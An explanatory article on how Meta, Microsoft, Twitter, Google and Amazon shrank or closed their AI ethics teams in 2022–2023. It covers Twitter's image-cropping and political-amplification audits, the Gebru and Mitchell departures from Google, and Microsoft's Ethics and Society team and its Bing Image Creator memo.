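# The 2022–2023 cuts to AI ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter

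## What AI ethics teams did and why they were easy to cut

Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Microsoft, Twitter, Google and Amazon closed or shrank the teams they employed to look for social harms in their own AI systems. During the same period, there were mass layoffs across the technology industry, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, to the public. Critics took the cuts as proof that companies considered ethics work disposable. Most of the companies that commented said the work continued elsewhere in the business.

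A responsible AI team, or AI ethics team, works to find and reduce the harms of a company's AI systems, such as bias against a group of users. Suppose a company is about to launch a feature that picks job adverts for each user. The responsible AI team asks the engineers what data they trained the model on and who its mistakes could harm. It then tests the feature on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching work histories, and finds that 300 of the men and 210 of the women see adverts for management jobs. The team traces the gap to old records in which men clicked on such adverts more often, and proposes retraining the model on better data, which would take three weeks. The product manager, who is responsible for the launch date, decides whether to delay it.

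Real reviews were often looser than that. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. Five of its nine authors are at Microsoft Research. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were usually reacting to a public incident or cared about the subject personally.

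Trust and safety is a different job from responsible AI, though people often count the two together. Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on what users may post, and Competition Policy International's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023) gives hate speech and misinformation as typical targets. In the job-advert case, they would take down a fraudulent advert, while the company's lawyers would ask whether the gap between men and women breaks discrimination law. The responsible AI team would want to close the gap even if it were legal. AdExchanger (2023), summarising a CNBC report, listed 200 content moderators at Meta alongside Twitter's small AI ethics team. A total that combines the two kinds of staff makes the loss of ethics staff look far larger than it was.

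Companies mainly organise responsible AI work in two ways. They either set up a central team, which advises many product teams and does not report to them, or embed responsible AI staff or duties inside the teams that build the products. Companies move back and forth between these arrangements, which one practitioner in *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion in AI products, called a "pendulum swing". Embedded staff may answer to the manager who wants to ship the product. Members of a central team can disagree with that manager more freely, but they have no product of their own, so an executive can abolish the team without delaying a launch.

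### Why companies hired them

The teams grew out of public pressure. After the 2016 US presidential election, critics accused Facebook of letting foreign governments spread propaganda to American voters. Technology companies then invested heavily in staff who studied the wider effects of their products, according to a March 2023 news report on the site Prasashan. *It's an especially bad time*, a CNN report (Duffy, 2023), traces the hiring of both election-safety staff and ethical AI teams to the same moment. Deng and colleagues write that most technology companies became active in responsible AI in 2018. Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Responsible Innovation team that same year and later closed it.

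US lawmakers passed few new rules, so a company that had hired ethics staff to answer its critics could let them go without much legal risk. It also had reason to doubt whether hiring them had helped. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that companies had kept being criticised anyway, and that chief executives might at some point ask, "is this worth the investment?" Harbath was talking mainly about trust and safety, but the question applies at least as strongly to ethics teams, because most users never see their work.

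### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

The best-known clash between such a team and its employer came two years before the layoffs. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whose research had exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors submitted a conference paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Google told Gebru to withdraw it, and by early December she no longer worked there.

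Gebru says Google fired her. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the full text of her email to an internal group for women and their allies. The email describes a meeting called at a few hours' notice and an order to retract the paper by the following week. When she asked for the objections, she learned that her manager could read them to her from a confidential document but that she could not know who had written them. She then set conditions for staying. "I hadn't resigned — I had asked for simple conditions first," she wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*.

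Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. He wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. According to Dean, reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He wrote that Gebru demanded the name of everyone he had consulted and their exact feedback, and said that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date". According to Prasashan, other employees disputed part of this account, saying that Google did not generally hold people to its publication rules.

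Gebru and Google disagreed over whether she was fired, but agreed that she had set conditions and Google had refused them. Even by Google's account, the company chose when she left. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes a message in which a manager accepted her resignation but told her that her employment should end sooner than her email proposed, because of what she had written to the internal group. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google staff, had signed a letter supporting her by 4 December.

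Google then fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she had used automated software to search emails for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, and that Google had locked her out of its network five weeks before firing her. Google confirmed the dismissal in a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), citing breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Days before the dismissal, it had put several of its AI ethics teams under one senior executive, Marian Croak.

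Neither departure was meant to cut costs, and Google kept an ethics group afterwards. But a co-lead of that group could not publish on her own subject when her managers objected, even though she had more public standing than almost anyone else in the field.

### Influence without authority

The most useful evidence on ordinary working life in these teams comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The lead author interviewed 25 people by video for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies. Four were machine learning staff without an ethics role, whom the researchers included to hear how others saw the work. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing public talks, conferences and webinars, but they did not directly observe work inside a company.

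Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly, but product managers controlled the money, staff and time. They often brought in the ethics staff only after engineers had trained a model and shortly before release, when any serious change had to be rushed. One former engineer said that no vice president would back the ethics team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch", so in the job-advert example, the team would not get its three-week delay.

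The teams' work was also hard to measure. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and preventing a harm adds to neither. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He does not think he saw any. Engineers who agreed to run fairness tests wanted a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, but often neither the law nor the research set one. A split of 300 to 210 looks bad to anybody, but it is much harder to say whether 300 to 280 would be acceptable.

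Companies also reorganised their teams frequently because they believed a flexible structure let them build faster. One intern had three bosses in three months. This was a nuisance for most engineers, but it was worse for ethics staff, who relied on personal relationships to get things done and could lose them in a reorganisation. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* describes a later example, in which a design manager found an accessibility expert who could help the team, then lost the contact because of a reorganisation and layoffs.

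All this left ethics staff able to advise and persuade, but with little authority. Some avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product instead. Only a small minority described a formal process in which a risky product needed a committee's approval. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own firm.

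The paper's 25 interviews can show that these problems exist and how they work, but not how common they are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy. The refusals could bias the results in either direction, because people with grievances may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may have the most to fear. The paper does not name any employers, so readers cannot match its findings to the five companies that made the cuts. One of its four authors worked at Google Research.

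A separate study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), drew on interviews with 26 US professionals and found the same lack of authority over products and the same dependence on support from the top. Interviewees made progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, but other concerns tended not to be acted on. The agreement lends the findings some support, though both studies rely on what ethics staff say about their own jobs, and because the samples are anonymous, some people may appear in both.

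Neither study was designed to show how executives choose whom to lay off, but it is fairly safe to infer that weak authority made the teams easy to cut. They could rarely block a launch and earned no revenue, so an executive looking for savings could cut them with little disruption over the next few quarters. In an article carried by Prasashan, Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team, told the reporter that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center".

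### The downturn and ChatGPT

By late 2022 many executives were looking for savings. Layoffs.fyi, a tracker cited by Competition Policy International, counted nearly 160,000 technology job cuts in 2022 and more than 101,000 in the first months of 2023. According to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022), Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public, and its shares had lost over half their value by September 2022. Fortune (2023) put the layoffs at 11,000 people at Meta, 18,000 at Amazon and about half of Twitter's 7,500 staff. Microsoft cut around 10,000 jobs, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut more than 12,000.

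The ethics cuts were tiny compared with those totals but severe relative to the size of the teams. Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* (2023), a repost of a Financial Times report, puts the number of staff affected "in the dozens". Meta laid off about 13% of its workforce that November, but it had already dissolved its entire Responsible Innovation team.

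The dates of the cuts fit only some of them to the explanation commentators often give, the race that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Meta and Twitter had acted by then, and Microsoft had already shrunk its team, although it was OpenAI's main backer and felt the pressure to ship early. ChatGPT better explains the cuts of 2023. Current and former employees of Google and Facebook said in Prasashan that their companies feared falling behind, and businesses that had once waited for internal teams to ask their questions were now moving faster.

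The table lists the cuts by their first date, using figures from press reports that do not always agree. Prasashan gives Twitter's team 18 members and AdExchanger 17. Gizmodo (2022) uses former members' posts to date the layoffs. The Financial Times reports that Microsoft closed its team during the general layoffs in January 2023. The table instead follows Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which describes a call on 6 March at which the last members heard the news. For Google there is no team name or number, only a source close to the company who told the Financial Times that some staff had gone.

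| Company | Team | Date | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | 20 to 24 people |
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society | October 2022; closed 6 March 2023 | 30 in 2020; 7 after October 2022; then none |
| Twitter | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | 3–4 November 2022 | 17 or 18, cut to 1 |
| Google | Some responsible AI staff | By March 2023 | Undisclosed |
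| Amazon (Twitch, its streaming service) | Responsible AI | March 2023 | A handful |

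## Twitter's machine learning ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team published much of its work, so outsiders can judge it more easily than most corporate ethics groups. Inside Twitter, people called the team META (unrelated to the company Meta). In April 2021 Twitter described it as a group of engineers, researchers and data scientists who looked for unintended harms in the company's algorithms and helped the company decide which to address first. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, told Tech Brew (2021) that academics could already publish papers, and that a team inside a company had a responsibility to "drive product changes".

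### The image-cropping audit

The team's best-known project began with user complaints. On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that Twitter's photo previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. The thread spread over the weekend, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), and other users started testing the previews on people of different races, genders and ages. Some also complained that the system cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads.

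Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company wrote that its staff had tested the system before launch by putting two faces into one picture, 200 times for each pair of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published this test and promised to rely less on automatic cropping. The 200 trials for each pair were too few to detect a small preference. Researchers later found that the system chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time. In 200 trials, a system with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

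*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) explains how Twitter's system chose which part of a photo to show. The system divided the photo into a grid and gave each point a saliency score, a prediction of how much people would look there. Its developers had trained the scoring model on recordings of eye movements. The system then trimmed the photo's width or height, keeping the highest-scoring point in view. If the scores were almost the same on the left and the right, it cropped to the centre.

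If a tall photo shows one person at the top with a score of 0.81 and another at the bottom with a score of 0.80, the preview shows only the first person every time anyone posts that photo. Only the top score counts, so even a tiny difference determines who appears, an effect the researchers named "argmax bias."

Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to the ethics team, and Mishra to another research group at Twitter. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they joined one random photo from each group side by side, ran the model and noted which photo contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair. If the model had no bias, the point would fall in each group's photos about 5,000 times. When white women were paired with Black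 men, it fell in the woman's photo about 6,350 times, or 63.5%. The other figures below come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which gives them as differences from 50%.

| Comparison | Share won by the first group |
|---|---|
| White women against Black men | 63.5% |
| Women against men | 58% |
| White women against Black women | 57% |
| White people against Black people | 54% |
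| White men against Black men | 52% |

The margin of error was about one percentage point, so even the 52% is unlikely to be due to chance. But that margin covers only the random draws. The smallest group had 213 photos, each used about 47 times in 10,000 draws, and photos of other people might have given somewhat different results.

The racial result also depended on joining the photos. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and compared the top scores, women still won more often than men. But the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men it reversed, with Black men winning more often. The rest of the picture therefore affected the scores too, and the model was not simply scoring white faces higher. The researchers suspected that contrast was the reason. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and Black faces had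 come out ahead in a Twitter user's small test on plain white backgrounds. They called the explanation speculative and wrote that it would not excuse the result. The joined photos are still the better test of the original complaint, which was about two people in one picture.

They found little support for the complaint that the crop focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of men and 100 of women, the crop missed the head at most three times per group, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. They still recommended removing the system. Even if it favored every group equally often, they argued, a crop could change what a picture meant, and the person who posted it had no say in how it was cropped.

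Twitter largely took this advice. In March 2021 it began showing standard-sized photos uncropped to a small group of mobile users, and in May, the month it published the audit, it extended this to everyone on its mobile apps. In September it told Tech Brew that it was still working on the change for its website. Gizmodo later credited the change to the team's research, but users had already persuaded Twitter to promise less automatic cropping before the researchers collected their photos. The audit may have persuaded the company to go further.

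### Paying outsiders to find bias

Yee thought the audit was too narrow, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. In the summer of 2021 the team asked the public to look for biases it had missed. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Chowdhury wanted to do the same for bias. Twitter (2021) shared the cropping code again and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August. The prizes totaled $7,000, half of it for first place, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

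The winner, a graduate student called Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces, varied their features and compared their scores. He found that the model favoured faces that looked slim, young, light-skinned and feminine. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) describes other entries, which showed that the algorithm sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Kulynych said that the contest had left too little time for rigour, but thought that early warnings were worth having even without proof. He also pointed out that many harms come from a system's design rather than from bugs, as when a feed spreads clickbait to keep people scrolling.

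Chowdhury argued for this kind of outside audit partly on grounds of fair pay. She told Tech Brew that users were already finding such problems and that companies were benefiting from their free labour. Outsiders could also notice harms that a small team would never think to test for.

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, liked the contest but criticised its scoring. Entries earned more points if a harm affected more people, which discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms. Costanza-Chock also thought bounties would not be enough without internal ethics teams, regulators and independent auditors.

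The contest also depended on support from executives. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief technology officer, approved it, and the team's product lead said mentioning his approval helped get it past other departments. The risk to Twitter was fairly low, since the code was already public and the company had partly retired it. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter's rules described it as a one-off.

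### Which politicians the timeline favoured

The team's study of political content was more ambitious and examined a system that Twitter was still using. In 2016 the company had begun ordering users' home timelines by predicted interest. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first, to measure the difference. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues compared these accounts with a random 4% that had the ranked timeline. In June 2020 the two groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, although only about 12% of them logged in on a given day. Five of the six authors listed the ethics team as their affiliation.

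They measured how many people in each group saw a set of tweets. As the ranked group was four times larger, they calculated amplification, leaving aside a small correction, as:

amplification = (people reached in the ranked group ÷ (4 × people reached in the newest-first group) − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reach 1,000 people in the newest-first group, they would reach 4,000 in the ranked group without amplification. If they reach 8,000, ranking has doubled the party's audience, which is an amplification of 100%.

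The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In six of them, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

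The gap disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians, which is possible because politicians' audiences overlap. If ranking gives two politicians 1,000 extra readers each, their party gains 2,000 readers if the readers are all different, but only 1,000 if they are the same people. The study therefore supports a claim about parties' combined reach, but it does not show that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one.

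A second analysis covered tweets linking to more than 6.2 million articles from US news outlets, with less clear results. Under one set of ratings of the outlets' politics, ranking amplified strongly right-leaning outlets slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones. Under another set, it amplified strongly left-leaning outlets noticeably less than the rest, and the other differences were mostly small.

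The two groups of users were not fully separate, because people on the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through the ranked timeline. Huszár and colleagues thought this made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. They also could not say what caused the gap between parties, so the study gave Twitter's engineers no particular fault to correct.

### The layoffs of November 2022

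Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. According to Business Insider's summary of a WIRED report, members of the ethics team had hurried to publish internal studies before the sale went through because they feared he would cut the team. The best-known political finding of Chowdhury's team was that Twitter's ranking had favoured the right. She later complained, in remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people mistook ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was really scientific.

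On the evening of Thursday 3 November, Chowdhury posted a screenshot that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. About half a dozen members of the team soon announced that they had been laid off. One of them, Kristian Lum, wrote that Twitter had cut "the entire META team minus one". Twitter as a whole lost about half its staff.

Musk said the cuts were needed because Twitter was losing money. In an email about the layoffs, the company told staff it wanted to put itself "on a healthy path", and Musk was reportedly also seeking up to $1 billion a year in infrastructure savings. Losses can explain why Twitter made large cuts, but not why it removed nearly all of this team, whose pay was a small part of its costs. Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked about the team and whether its work would continue.

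The company also disbanded its human rights team that week, and The Quint reported deep cuts to its communications department. Musk may have kept only the staff he thought the site needed to run, whether or not he objected to the ethics team's research. That would fit Chowdhury's view that companies treat ethics as a cost.

Ali Alkhatib, who directed a data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco, called the team one of the few corporate ethics groups worth taking seriously. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, also praised its researchers, but said in WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team* that any impact inside Twitter was "hard to discern from the outside".

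The public record supports Riedl's view. The clearest product change linked to the team is the end of automatic cropping, which Twitter had already promised to reduce. The team may have had more influence in private. When Twitter introduced the team's work in 2021, it warned that the results might not always lead to visible changes.

### Musk's open algorithm

Musk had said he wanted Twitter's algorithm to be open. Tangermann pointed out in *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm* that Musk had fired the people working on that. Joan Deitchman, a former engineering manager on the team, said it had been researching ways to make the algorithms more transparent and give users more choice over them.

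Published code shows how a company built its system, but researchers auditing whom the system favours also need to know what people posted and who saw it. WIRED made a similar point at the time, noting that Twitter used many algorithms and that outsiders would struggle to understand them without live data on tweets, views and likes. The amplification study relied on data of this kind.

Twitter, which Musk later renamed X, published ranking code in 2023. Critics called it a tangle with many hand-written filters, according to PPC Land (2026). On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release all the code that decides which posts and adverts X recommends within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes. PPC Land reported that X published the code for its main feed around 20 January. The new system replaced the hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, which Musk's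 company xAI develops.

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that the release does not seem to include the weightings that determine how prominently posts appear. X probably also runs a specialised model instead of the published version of Grok. Outsiders can therefore study the system's general design but cannot work out why X shows a particular post so widely.

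It is unclear whether X has run a bias audit since the layoffs. Outside researchers have published several, with far fewer users than Twitter's own study had. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* relied on volunteers, only 51 of whom were on the far left. It estimated the amplification of far-left accounts those 51 followed at 21.8%, with a plausible range of 5% to 43%. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's ranking with a newest-first feed and found that the ranking promoted more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side.

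In 2023, Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed for seven weeks. The ranked feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. The researchers paid the participants and did not need X's cooperation, but the experiment was possible only because X let users choose between the two feeds.

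## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tried to get involved while designers and engineers were still deciding what a product would do, whereas Twitter's team mostly studied systems that were already running. According to *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft article by the team's leader, the team employed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists.

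Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018, including fairness and transparency. In 2019 it created the Office of Responsible AI and issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook based on those principles, according to Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). The Office coordinates company-wide rules and reviews the riskiest uses of AI. Ethics and Society helped product teams work out what the principles meant for their products. A former member told Platformer that people would read the Office's principles and not know how to apply them. The former member said the team's job was to show them how and "to create rules in areas where there were none".

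One of its tools was a card game called Judgment Call. Players choose a product, real or fictional, and list the people it affects, including those who never use it and those it shuts out. According to Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game*, each player then draws cards showing a rating, one of the affected people and an ethical principle. The player writes a review of the product as that person, and the group discusses the reviews.

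Suppose a team building an image generator plays the game, and an engineer draws cards for a low rating, an illustrator and fairness. The engineer might write, "People type in my name and get pictures in my style for nothing. I have lost two commissions this month." The team then has to decide whether the tool should accept artists' names at all, a much more specific question than whether the product is fair.

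The game's obvious weakness is that the engineer is only guessing what an illustrator would say. Microsoft warned that the game could not replace proper user research. The team also published a method called Community Jury, in which the people a product affects question its makers for at least an hour and a half and suggest changes. In a third exercise, Harms Modeling, teams list possible harms, from physical injury to the erosion of democracy, and rate how severe, widespread and likely each is. Microsoft named no product that had changed because of these exercises, and a team that played Judgment Call was free to ignore what came up.

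### From 30 people to none

The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft, but how many is unclear because the team's size just before the reorganisation is not public.

John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about the company's effects on society and that the harms were significant. Montgomery said he did not think he would, because the pressures would stay the same and the staff could not see everything he could.

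When staff questioned him further, he said the team was "evolving", not going away. More of the work would happen inside product teams, and the "central hub" would hand over some of its responsibilities.

This was more than a month before the public release of ChatGPT, but a small group of Microsoft's leaders and responsible AI experts had been using similar OpenAI technology since early that summer. Microsoft later wrote that advances it had expected around 2033 were going to arrive in 2023. When the company relaunched its search engine, Bing, with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

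The remaining members told Platformer that they were now too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery called them to a meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was closing the team after all. The Financial Times, in the article reposted by Creatori di Futuro, dates the closure to January, probably because Microsoft announced its company-wide layoffs that month. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Microsoft planned to complete those layoffs by March.

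Montgomery's explanation, speed, is more convincing than saving money, because he gave it privately to the people affected and it did not flatter the company. Saving money is a poor explanation for the October cut, since most of the staff stayed on Microsoft's payroll. It fits the March layoffs slightly better, but seven salaries were trivial for a company that had invested $11 billion in OpenAI.

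### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. In a memo quoted by Platformer, the team wrote that testers had entered only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, and that the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works".

The team warned in the memo that this could damage artists' brands and that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's. It also raised two problems beyond this product. Few artists had probably agreed to AI training on their work, and many did not know how easily such tools could produce variations of it. OpenAI had begun giving users full ownership of the images they made, which the team thought was ethically suspect if an image replicated someone else's work.

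Platformer describes two of the several safeguards the team proposed. Microsoft could block users from entering the names of living artists, or it could set up a marketplace that offered an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff.

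Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have rejected these two proposals and made other changes, but its reply, as reported, did not specify any. Microsoft did not adopt the name block even though the memo described the problem as a threat to the company's reputation.

Microsoft did offer artists a weaker protection. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* found a single sentence about it in the tool's help pages, which said that living artists could report their names to Microsoft to limit the images associated with them. By May 2024 celebrities and organisations could make the same request through a complaints form, according to Microsoft's *What is Image Creator?*

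The memo's version would have protected every living artist from the start. Under Microsoft's version, illustrators first had to learn that the tool existed, suspect that people were using their names in it, and find the form. Microsoft then promised only to "limit" images made using their names. The form did not address the use of artists' work in training.

In August 2026 Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* told users of Bing Image Creator to upload only images they owned or had the rights to use. That may discourage people from copying a picture directly, but it does not stop them from asking for an artist's style by name. The tool can now also run on Microsoft's own model, MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's account of testing the model, in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), listed violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks and did not mention artists.

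### Crampton's defence

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and the head of the Office of Responsible AI, defended the closure in May 2023 in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use OpenAI's models, and had moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams to give those teams specialist knowledge. It then made what she called the "hard decision" to close the rest of the team, which affected seven people.

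Crampton argued that no single team or discipline could make a company of Microsoft's size use AI responsibly. Microsoft had therefore spread the work across the business, as it did for privacy, security and accessibility. Each main business group had a senior leader in charge of responsible AI, supported by a network of "champions" who advised their colleagues. Nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. She said that the total had grown since 2017 and that Microsoft planned to hire more people and move more existing staff to full-time responsible AI work.

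Crampton's account matches Montgomery's on the facts. He had described the move into product teams seven months earlier, so Microsoft did not invent it in response to bad press. But Crampton presented the closure as a lesson about which structures work best and did not mention the pressure to ship, which Montgomery had put first.

Crampton's figures show that Microsoft kept most of its responsible AI staff. Seven people would have been about 5% of the full-time group. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft said it had hundreds of people in its Office of Responsible AI. This looks like a misunderstanding, because Crampton's 350 people were spread across the whole company and included people in sales. Her figures do not show how many of them did the work that Ethics and Society had done.

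### What Microsoft counted later

Microsoft has published an annual report on its responsible AI work since 2024. The figures below come from Crampton's post and the 2024 and 2026 reports.

| Period | What Microsoft counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | People working on responsible AI | Nearly 350, including 129 full time |
| End of 2023 | People working on responsible AI | Over 400, more than half full time |
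| 2023 | Sensitive Use cases | 300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Sensitive Use cases | More than 450 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Reviews of generative AI before release | Nearly 2,500 |

The two staff counts appear to measure the same thing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) puts the growth in the second half of 2023 at 16.6%, which would take 350 people to about 408. If more than half of them were full time, the full-time group had grown by at least 76, from 129 to at least 205. The total grew by only about 58 in that period, so some of the new full-time staff had probably been doing the work part time. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the additions included both existing employees and new hires, as Crampton had promised. The growth in full-time staff is the best evidence that Microsoft did not abandon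 the work after closing the team.

It is harder to tell what these people did. In a critical article, *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that the 400 were equivalent to about 300 full-time staff, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. The 4% is rough, because it divides Microsoft's figure by another firm's count of Microsoft's AI employees from a year earlier. The Center also objected that Microsoft's definition of responsible AI covered research to help natural scientists and studies of when programmers found code suggestions useful. Such work may be valuable, but it differs from looking for harms in a product before launch.

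Microsoft included headcount in the key takeaways of its 2024 report, but not in those of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) or its 2026 report, which emphasises reviews instead. A company can carry out more reviews with fewer people by spending less time on each.

The Sensitive Use figures are fairly comparable with one another. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A central team then tells them how they must reduce the risk. Cases rose by about half between 2023 and the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% of the recent cases involved systems built for particular customers, so the increase does not necessarily mean closer scrutiny of Microsoft's own products.

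The 2,500 generative AI reviews are a different, broader category. Staff answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. Some of these reviews may be far less thorough than a Sensitive Use case, and some products may appear in both counts, so adding the two totals would be a mistake.

### Embedding or a central team

The volume of reviews is a good argument for embedding. If the last seven members of Ethics and Society had handled all 2,500, each would have had about 357 a year, or more than one every working day. Even with 30 people, each would have had 83. A small central team can study a few products closely, as this one did with Bing Image Creator, but can't follow every product Microsoft makes.

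People inside a product team also know its plans early and understand its users. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot for Security, an AI tool for staff who investigate cyberattacks. Early in development, the product team and its champion realised that the tool might count as a Sensitive Use and reported it. Security analysts sometimes need to look at offensive text or malicious code, so filtering it out would have made the tool less useful. The team instead let analysts choose when to see it. An outside adviser who did not know the job could easily have recommended a filter.

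The case for a central team is mainly about independence. At Microsoft, senior leaders choose the champions from within their own organisations, so a champion who wants to delay a launch may have to argue with the people who appointed them. In *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, said Microsoft's arrangements were "probably not long-term stable" without a central team, although she had visited the company several years earlier and thought it had sincerely tried to spread ethical principles through the business. One laid-off employee told Platformer that nobody would now look at the design of AI products as a whole.

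However, Ethics and Society is an awkward example for this side of the argument. It was separate from the product teams, but it belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation, and the executive who cut it had orders to ship quickly. The team wrote a frank memo about Bing Image Creator but had no power to make anyone adopt the safeguards.

The Office of Responsible AI has more authority. It can impose requirements on Sensitive Uses, and Crampton reports to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, instead of to the head of a product group. Microsoft kept this central office, which enforced rules, and closed the central team that looked for problems the rules did not yet cover, so it did not replace a central system with an embedded one. One such problem is copying an artist's style, which does not clearly meet any of the Sensitive Use criteria.

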